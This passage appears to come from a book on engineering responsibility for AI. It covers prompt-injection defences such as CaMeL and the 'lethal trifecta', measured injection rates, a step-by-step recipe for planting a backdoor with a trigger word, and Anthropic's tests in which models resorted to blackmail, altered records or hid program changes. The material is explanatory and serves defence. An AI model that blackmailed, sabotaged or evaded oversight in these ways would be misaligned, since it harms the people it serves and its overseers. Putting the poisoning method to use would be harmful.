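Programmers have dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. (The iPhone's Wi-Fi bug was similar, since the phone treated a network's name as formatting commands.) The solution is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database uses the text to fill the blank but never treats it as a command.

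In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned security professionals not to expect a cure for language models like the one for SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a model has no separate place for data. Developers can label an email as data, but the label is only more text for the model to continue. They can also train the model to give priority to its instructions, or run a second program that looks for attacks. All of these measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

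David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully removed. He suggests treating it as a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into using powers that they don't have themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may be a poor use for a language model.

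This argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed, and it does not show that attacks must keep succeeding at a high rate. David C claims only "a good chance" that the problem will last. People also receive instructions and information in one stream, and some of them wire money to fraudsters who write a convincing email. Still, according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

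The NCSC's David C also fears that companies are repeating the mistake made with SQL by adding language models to most of their software without protecting it. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites and few were protected.

### Planning before reading

If a model that reads strangers' text will sometimes obey it, a designer can give that model nothing to do harm with. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Suppose Maria asks for the due date of the plumber's invoice to go into her calendar:

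1. A planning model sees Maria's request but none of her email. It writes a short program: find the plumber's latest email, get the due date from it, and create a calendar entry for that date.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs this program line by line.
3. When the program needs the due date, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This one has no tools and can return only a date.
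4. The interpreter labels the date as coming from the plumber's email.
5. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that the company wrote in advance. One rule might allow a date from anybody to go into Maria's own calendar. Another might require her approval before the assistant sends a private document to an address that it found in a stranger's email.

If the invoice also contains a command to forward Maria's messages, the second model may well be fooled, but it can still produce only a date. The program has no forwarding step and the email can't add one, so the designers don't have to anticipate how an attacker will word the command.

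The plumber can still supply a false date, which does little harm in a calendar. But if Maria had asked the assistant to pay the invoice, a false account number would be a valid value, just as a forged glucose reading is for the pump. The rules in step 5 would have to catch it, probably by requiring Maria to confirm the account.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defences: limiting which tools the agent can use for a task, marking untrusted text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text. On AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than any of them and lost comparatively little usefulness.

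The loss of seven percentage points is an average, however, and it varies with the kind of request. CaMeL suits requests whose steps are clear from the start, but is much less suited to "do whatever Ben asks in his email", because the planning model would have to plan without access to Ben's instructions. Someone who bought an assistant to handle that kind of request would lose much more than the average.

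The interpreter must also be built correctly. It runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some of Python's features make it hard to predict where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. It also explains why a *sandbox*, which confines an agent to certain programs and connections, isn't enough by itself. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's rules can stop that message because they depend on where the data came from.

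### Agents that do less

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turns the idea into a general principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. The paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current kind of model. Each of its patterns therefore gives up some of what an agent could do. Three of them would change Maria's assistant as follows:

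- The assistant chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. It could open her calendar or mark her mail as read, but it couldn't summarise anything.
- The assistant commits itself to a list of actions before it reads any mail. If Maria asks it to send her boss a summary of the day's meetings, a malicious calendar entry could corrupt the summary but could not send it to anybody else.
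- A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as a score.

The last pattern would help with an example from David C, in which a job applicant adds text to a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant might still raise their own score, but the text would never reach the copies of the model that score the other applicants. The recruiter could no longer ask the model which of two CVs is better, because no copy would receive both.

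A simpler rule is that no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out. Willison, the programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Stealing data by injection takes all three, because the attacker needs something to steal, a way to give the instruction and a way to receive the result. Maria could have an assistant that reads all her mail and files but only displays text on her screen, or one that answers strangers but can't open her files. Both would be useful, though neither could do all of a secretary's work.

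The protection comes from limiting what the agent can do, so it doesn't depend on how hard the model is to fool. But designers have to apply the rule strictly. "The power to send things out" covers more than email, because an agent that can load a web page can send information in the address it requests. The rule is aimed at data theft, so an agent without access to private data could still delete something or place an order.

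David C recommends a related rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. This is a form of least privilege, and designers can apply it without knowing anything about language models by asking, for example, whether they would let the stranger who wrote an email use the tool directly.

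### What the published success rates measure

Developers also train models to resist injection, and some now publish how often attacks still succeed. Cross reports figures from October 2026 showing that 0.01% of injections in direct messages succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, compared with 2.87% of those in outside content such as web pages and files. The second rate is the one that matters for Maria's assistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

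Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions that worked well across different models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

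Anthropic itself warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its older model Opus 5 illustrates this. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time when it came out. In the September card the figure for the same model is 4.8%, after Gray Swan's test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. (The way Anthropic ran the test had also changed slightly.)

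The card therefore also reports tests with an attacker that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. For browsers, Anthropic reused attacks that people had developed against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario. These are the results for Fable 5.1, first without and then with the company's additional safeguards against injection:

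| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Measured injection rates for this model range from zero to 57%, so no single figure is representative. Anthropic regards the coding tests as harsher than real life, because real attackers don't know exactly what system they face and risk detection with each attempt. That argument is reasonable for a company's private coding agent but weaker for an email assistant on general sale, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private.

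In the coding tests, a precaution against one danger seems to have increased another. Anthropic has a filter that detects requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the filter didn't assign requests at random. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

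### One per cent, a thousand times

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and the chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. A defense that blocks 99% of attempts therefore gives almost no protection against someone who can keep trying.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeating a failed attack on the harder ones gains little. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 operating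 a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger to any one target, though attacks still succeeded against more than half of these targets.

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends one email to a thousand people can expect about ten victims. But if all thousand use the same assistant, the results are likely to be similar, and an email that fools one copy may fool most of them. An attacker who has tested emails on a purchased copy will send only one that works. The average over all attacks includes the emails that failed in testing, so it is a very poor guide to how often the email that arrives will succeed.

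A measured rate of zero needs the same caution. In the browser test with safeguards, all 1,100 attempts failed. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, even if the attempts were independent and resembled real attacks. The test reused attacks on an older model without adapting them to the new one. In 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on the same kind of safeguard, which Anthropic calls auto mode, in its coding product. Willison (2026) relays Rehberger's claim that the attack works 80% of the time. The results come from different products and don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the zero rate would have misjudged what the safeguard could do.

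### What failures on odd inputs reveal

Language models that nearly always behave well also fail on other unusual text, and sometimes give bizarre replies to strings that mean nothing to a person. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues against building superhuman AI, take these failures as a sign that the models' behaviour is alien, even though it usually looks human. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that the failures are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conditions.

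Each side is partly right, as the lift example shows. A controller that checks floor numbers and one that doesn't will behave identically for years if people request only floors 1 to 20. Requesting floor 99 reveals the difference, so an odd input can expose how a machine works when ordinary use can't. But rides to floors 1 to 20 are as safe as they were before anyone learned that the controller never checks its input.

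The kind of failure also matters. An assistant that forwards Maria's messages because of an instruction in an email has obeyed the wrong person. Gullible employees make the same mistake, and nobody concludes that they have alien goals. A bizarre reply to a meaningless string is better evidence that a model handles language differently from people, but such a failure needn't make the model unfit for ordinary use. Optical illusions make nearly everyone misjudge the length of a line, and people still see well enough to drive.

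The disagreement depends largely on whether conditions will stay ordinary. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems far more capable than today's, which might face situations that their training never included. If so, behaviour on odd inputs could be the best available evidence of how they would act. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's reply is stronger for a model that works on familiar material, such as a company's own archive of letters. It gives no reassurance to the designer of an email assistant, because strangers can send it email and some of them are looking for odd inputs.

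### Releasing a product with a weakness nobody can fix

A company that sells such an assistant can't claim that injection was unforeseeable, because a government agency has publicly explained the problem and model developers publish how often their models fail. Under the strong version of the common answer, this would mean that every product that reads outside text with a language model is negligently designed.

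That goes too far. Nobody can leave out a precaution that doesn't exist, and a complete cure for injection doesn't exist. Companies can, however, limit what a fooled model is able to do. David C suggests assuming that the worst case is an attacker with direct access to the model's tools, and this assumption separates products that use the very same model:

- An assistant only displays summaries on Maria's screen. An attacker could make it display a false one, which is a nuisance and occasionally worse, but she can open the original message.
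- A shop's assistant answers customers and can look up only the record of the customer who is writing. An attacker who takes control of it gets their own order history.
- An assistant reads mail from anybody, opens every file in the company and sends messages without asking. An attacker who takes control of it gets everything.

A careful company could release the first two. Releasing the third is hard to defend as long as the published rates suggest that a persistent attacker will often get through, and designs such as CaMeL would remove much of the danger while making the assistant only modestly less useful. The company might reply that its customers want an assistant that can do everything and that they accept the risk. Maria can accept a risk to her own files, but her inbox also contains the secrets of other people who haven't accepted it.

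Asking Maria to approve each message would help, but if she has to approve fifty a day, she will soon stop reading them. Monitoring helps too, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. If the company cuts off a sender after five failures, an attack with a 1% success rate has less than a 5% chance of working before then. But this won't stop an attacker who practised elsewhere and needs only one attempt.

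For some products, the sensible precaution is to give the model no access to the dangerous part. The pump's engineers might want a language model to suggest a lower dose when a patient types "I'm going for a run." They could let the patient confirm the suggestion with a button, but the chip that stores the dose limit should never receive anything the model writes.

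## AI models shaped by hostile or alarming training text

Prompt injection works on a finished model, but text written by strangers can also change a model during training. Training data is therefore also input, and the threat model should list it separately.

### A chatbot that learned from its abusers

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that picked up speech habits from its users. Some users set out to teach it abuse, and it soon posted racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database. Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reports that many people believe users told Tay to "repeat after me" and it retained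 the phrases.

Microsoft took full responsibility, but some people in the field thought bot makers shouldn't have to. The AI developer Alex Champandard objected that blaming them would halt progress in creative AI, and that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), the AI researcher Joanna Bryson disagrees, pointing out that Photoshop is a tool people use to make their own pictures. If Microsoft had offered a bot-making kit and 4% of users had made abusive bots, we might condemn those users. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft made and encouraged the public to talk to. Bryson adds that Tay was worse than the state of the art in 2016.

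In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) hold developers to a stricter standard when their software learns from the public. Ordinary software stays the same after release, so its developers can trace an error back to the code. Software that learns from the public keeps changing, so the version tested before release is soon replaced. The three conclude that its developers should always expect this kind of trouble, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

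Taken literally, that is the strong version of the common answer again, since nobody can know everything a learning program will do. But the three also think people should have monitored Tay for at least its first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the offensive tweets. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. If one person can check ten a minute, ten people working at once could have checked every tweet before it appeared, and Microsoft could also have made Tay tweet less often. Anyone who had spent time on Twitter could have predicted that strangers would teach a chatbot to swear, so the criticism of Microsoft is justified under the weak version too.

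### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Tay learned from the public after its release, and its failure was obvious within hours. Today's language models do most of their learning before release. Developers first *pretrain* a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and then *post-train* it to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into the pretraining data. *Data poisoning* means planting material in training data to make the model misbehave. One form creates a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger phrase appears.

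Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison, because they train on more text. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made each poisoned document as follows:

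1. Take up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document.
2. Add the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets.
3. Add between 400 and 900 tokens picked at random, which read as gibberish.

They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. With three runs of every combination, this came to 72 models. They then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end.

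A hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The result resembles a computer that fails on a particular word, except that the fault came from the training data, not from a check that a programmer left out. The training program worked as its developers intended. Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault because hardly anyone types the trigger by accident, and a long record without failures doesn't protect against someone who knows the phrase. A tester who tried a similar phrase would get no hint either. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German,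 but similar-looking phrases did not.

Gibberish is only a nuisance in most products, but more harmful backdoors are possible, at least for an attacker with better access. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the examples used to post-train two existing models, so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. For one of the models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. But a company usually collects such examples itself or buys them from contractors, so an attacker would need to get into that supply rather than just put up a web page.

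The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. Two earlier studies suggest that backdoors can persist, but Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. One trained models of every size on the same amount of text, which real developers don't do, and the other did not plant its backdoors during pretraining. In their own experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen documents into the training set, and that defenders have an advantage because they move second and can inspect both the data and the model.

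Even so, no developer can now argue that a few hundred bad pages will have no effect among billions of good ones. Documents that break off into gibberish are fairly easy to remove, but 250 documents in fluent English that teach a model to recommend one company's software whenever a certain phrase appears would be much harder to find. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to assume that the model may contain a backdoor and limit what the model can do. It needs the same precaution against injected instructions.

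### Blackmail and stories about evil AI

Text may also cause harm that its writers didn't intend. In 2025 Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in a fictional firm. The AI controlled the firm's email, which contained a plan to shut the AI down and evidence that an executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of the trials.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Maybe me too’*. Vermes suggests in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* that the company should take responsibility for its model instead of blaming everything humanity has written.

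The technical post behind the announcement makes a narrower claim. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of training for other abilities.
- The safety training had a gap, and in situations that it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

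The researchers think the blackmail resulted largely from a gap between Claude's safety training and the test. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chats, while the test let the model use tools and act on its own. In a related test about sabotage, they also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

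The researchers then tried several ways to fill the gap. In one, they trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of chats in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well as a set of scenarios 28 times its size.

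The team also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that act admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories had not been written to resemble the test. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. A perfect score on one test is limited evidence, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study describes other simulations in which AI agents altered records or hid a change to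 a program.

These experiments are good evidence that text of the kind used in pretraining affects how a model acts. They are much weaker evidence that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because the researchers added stories about good AI without removing the bad ones. The added stories could have reduced blackmail whatever its cause. Other explanations fit the same results. Claude may have learned the behavior from the many online stories in which a human employee about to lose a job uses a secret against the boss. The test also reads like fiction, and when a story mentions an affair early, a character usually exploits it later. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a drama.

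### Changing only what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing about AI affects the models trained on it. The study compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news reports, lectures and science fiction. AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

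The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the remaining questions, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each version picked the harmful action before post-training.

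| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model that read little about AI did better than the ordinary one, which gives some support to Musk's question. But the filter caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless writing about AI, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from alarming text. Adding documents about badly behaved AI is a more direct test, and it had a small effect of six percentage points on the matching questions and none on the others. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

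Much of that benefit remained after post-training. After all four versions had received the same post-training, the ordinary model picked the harmful action 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25.

The model trained on extra stories about bad AI ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if early training included many examples of it. When they added the bad examples late in training instead, some of the damage lasted.

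Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with rates of harmful choices after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. A developer could therefore use this method on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. It lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

These results come from small models choosing between two written answers, a very different task from acting as an agent with access to a company's email. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the team could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The team's post-training included little aimed at the dangers in the questions, so a developer with better post-training might see a smaller difference. However, Anthropic's experiments with larger models also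 suggest that good examples help.

### Whose job is it to fix this?

Yudkowsky had in effect answered Musk ten months earlier, in July 2025. He compared an AI that behaves worse as people voice concern about it to a nuclear reactor that becomes more reactive as its coolant boils off. In a reactor like the one at Chernobyl, graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, while the cooling water mostly absorbs them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the water boils, the chain reaction speeds up and the extra heat boils more water.

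A reactor's designer is responsible for allowing for the boiling point of water, which is known in advance. Alarm about AI is just as predictable, because people who think a machine is dangerous will say so, and stories about murderous robots are older than electronic computers. A developer who collects text from the whole internet can't call such stories an unforeseeable input.

The comparison is less helpful for judging whether the developer was negligent. Canada's CANDU reactors also become somewhat more reactive when their coolant boils, and their designers compensate with fast shutdown systems. Negligence depends on how strong the effect is and what the designer did about it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, extra alarming text had a weak effect. An AI developer also has far more time to respond than a reactor operator, because months pass between collecting the text and releasing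 the model, and the developer can test the model before anyone relies on it.

Some people nevertheless think writers should help keep such text out of training data. In March 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, published a warning titled *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. One reader of his post argued that people who discuss dangerous AI in public have a responsibility to keep the text away from programs that collect training data. Website operators can limit how fast they serve pages, or use a robots.txt file to ask these programs to stay out.

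This is easy for a website's owner to do, but it achieves little. Crawlers can ignore the file, as the reader more or less conceded by saying that none of these methods is foolproof, and other sites will quote the text anyway. Turner wants developers to change the training and doesn't want pessimists to stop talking. He doubts that their silence would make a difference among trillions of other tokens. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project also rejects the demand that it stop publishing scenarios in which AI turns against people.

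Another reader, Martin Randall, argued that the warnings did no harm if training on unfiltered human writing can't make an AI dangerous. If it can, developers need to know that, and somebody has to write about it. Silence would have been better only if human writing were safe to train on apart from the passages about dangerous AI. Even then, silence would have come too late, because films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exist.

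Randall's argument shows that somebody should write about the danger, but it doesn't show that more such writing is harmless. The table gives a stronger reason against silence. When most of the text about AI was removed, the model chose the harmful action 31% of the time on the matching questions. When that text was kept and good examples were added, it did so 9% of the time. Many of those good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful act and decides against it, so nobody could write them without describing the harmful act.

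The two remedies also differ in how many people must cooperate. Silence would require novelists, journalists, researchers and everyone who quotes them to agree. In Tice and colleagues' late-stage experiment, a single developer needed only 500 million tokens of artificial text, about 0.1% of the text the model had already been trained on. That developer also chooses the rest of the training text and decides whether the model is fit to release. The developer is therefore responsible for the effects of innocent text. Anthropic half concedes this in a post on X, where it admits that its post-training at the time wasn't making the behaviour any better.

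A few kinds of writing do call for some care. Tice and colleagues think it may still be worth filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model that learned them might detect when someone is watching. Researchers who publish such descriptions could include a standard marker in the file, so that developers can find the file and leave it out of the training data. The marker takes one line of text, and people can still read the work.

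## What safety standards and regulations demand

An outsider can hardly check whether a company is taking reasonable care before somebody gets hurt. Industries whose products can kill people have therefore turned reasonable care into duties that are easier to check, such as staying below a maximum failure rate or running a test and keeping the results. Many of these duties come from *standards*, which committees of engineers write and companies follow by choice or because a customer insists. Others come from regulations, which are law.

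Suppose a company makes a robot arm that lifts engine parts in a factory and takes its instructions over the factory's network. A laser scanner monitors the floor, and the arm has to stop when anybody comes within two metres. The company needs to know how reliably the arm must stop.

### Failure rates for hardware, methods for software

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). A SIL sets how likely a safety function must be to do its job. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes this from what the function has to do, which here is to stop the arm. Engineers choose a level by considering how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people go near it, whether they could get out of the way, and how often the danger would arise.

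The measure depends on how often the function has to act, as Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains. The brake that catches a falling lift may wait for years, so the standard limits the chance that it fails when someone needs it. The robot's stop acts many times a day, so the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour. These are the bands, a draft of which appears in the ILO Encyclopaedia:

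| Level | Acts at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

If the robot's stop must meet SIL 2 and a thousand of these robots each run 6,000 hours a year, the company may expect between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures a year across all of them. A failure injures someone only if a person is too close at the time.

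Target failure rates suit parts that wear out, because engineers know roughly how often a relay sticks. Software fails on particular inputs, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates. IEC 61508 therefore lists development and testing techniques for software, which it recommends more strongly at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), instead of requiring a measured failure rate. A buyer can learn from a program's SIL 3 label how the supplier developed it, which is weaker information than how often it fails. The target failure rates also don't apply to attacks.

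### Testing aircraft software on abnormal input

DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, sorts programs into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, Level E software needs no testing, but tests at Level C and above must show "no untoward behaviour" on abnormal inputs or conditions. Testers might send values that are out of range, corrupt a message from another computer, or try to switch modes when that isn't allowed.

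The standard also requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. If NATS and its supplier had written all the logic for duplicate codes as formal requirements and traced them this way, the missing part would have shown up as a requirement without any code.

These tests compare a program with its requirements, so they can miss a mistake in the requirements, such as the one behind the accident on Qantas Flight 72. DO-178C is newer than that software, but a tester working from the same specification today could easily test one false spike without testing a second one 1.2 seconds later.

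### Triggering conditions and foreseeable misuse in cars

Uber's car in Tempe had no broken part. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a dead sensor or a programming error, and is poorly suited to cases where everything works as designed but the design can't handle a situation on the road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers those cases.

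The standard's main concept is the *triggering condition*, a condition on the road that makes the car react hazardously. Low sun shining into the camera can be a triggering condition, as can a person pushing a bicycle across the road between junctions. The condition does harm only in combination with a weakness in the design, such as software that assigns no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The standard requires engineers to look for such combinations, decide whether the car's response is acceptable and, if it isn't, change the system or restrict where it operates.

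According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, engineers must show that a car behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown dangerous ones are sufficiently unlikely. A list of scenarios can support only the first claim. Supporting the second takes a great deal of driving. By the 3/n rule, even a million independent trips without an incident show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 330,000 trips.

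ISO 21448 also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the designer didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, if a car steers itself well for an hour, some drivers will stop watching the road, and the designer has to plan for them. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". Engineers who followed only this standard would have to consider a stop sign covered in snow, but could ignore one that somebody had altered to fool the camera.

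### How attackers got into the rules

Safety standards were developed to deal with accidents, and they typically leave deliberate attacks to security standards. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 did not cover precautions against unauthorised people. The 2010 edition requires engineers to consider malevolent actions when they identify hazards, but refers them to security standards for most of the detail.

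In 2021 the car industry got a separate standard for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers list what an attacker could do to the car, rate the harm, and trace the routes by which someone could cause it. They then rate how feasible an attack is, rather than estimating how often it will happen. They can base this rating, for instance, on the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment the attack takes, and on how long the attacker needs access to the car. This resembles Schneier's attack trees, with effort in place of money.

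UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to anticipate attacks. Before they can get approval to sell a type of vehicle, they need a certified cybersecurity management system and must show that the vehicle type is protected against attacks. The threats they must consider include attacks on a vehicle's sensors and people being tricked, according to VicOne's *What is UN R155?*. The current text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), and its requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* reports that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026.

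In December 2022, the US Congress added section 524B, which covers the cybersecurity of medical devices, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It took effect in March 2023 and applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads "can connect" broadly, so a pump with a radio or a USB port probably counts. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and it must provide updates, as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. A company applying today to sell a pump it couldn't update, like the recalled MiniMed pumps, would have great difficulty meeting these requirements.

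### The European rules on malicious input

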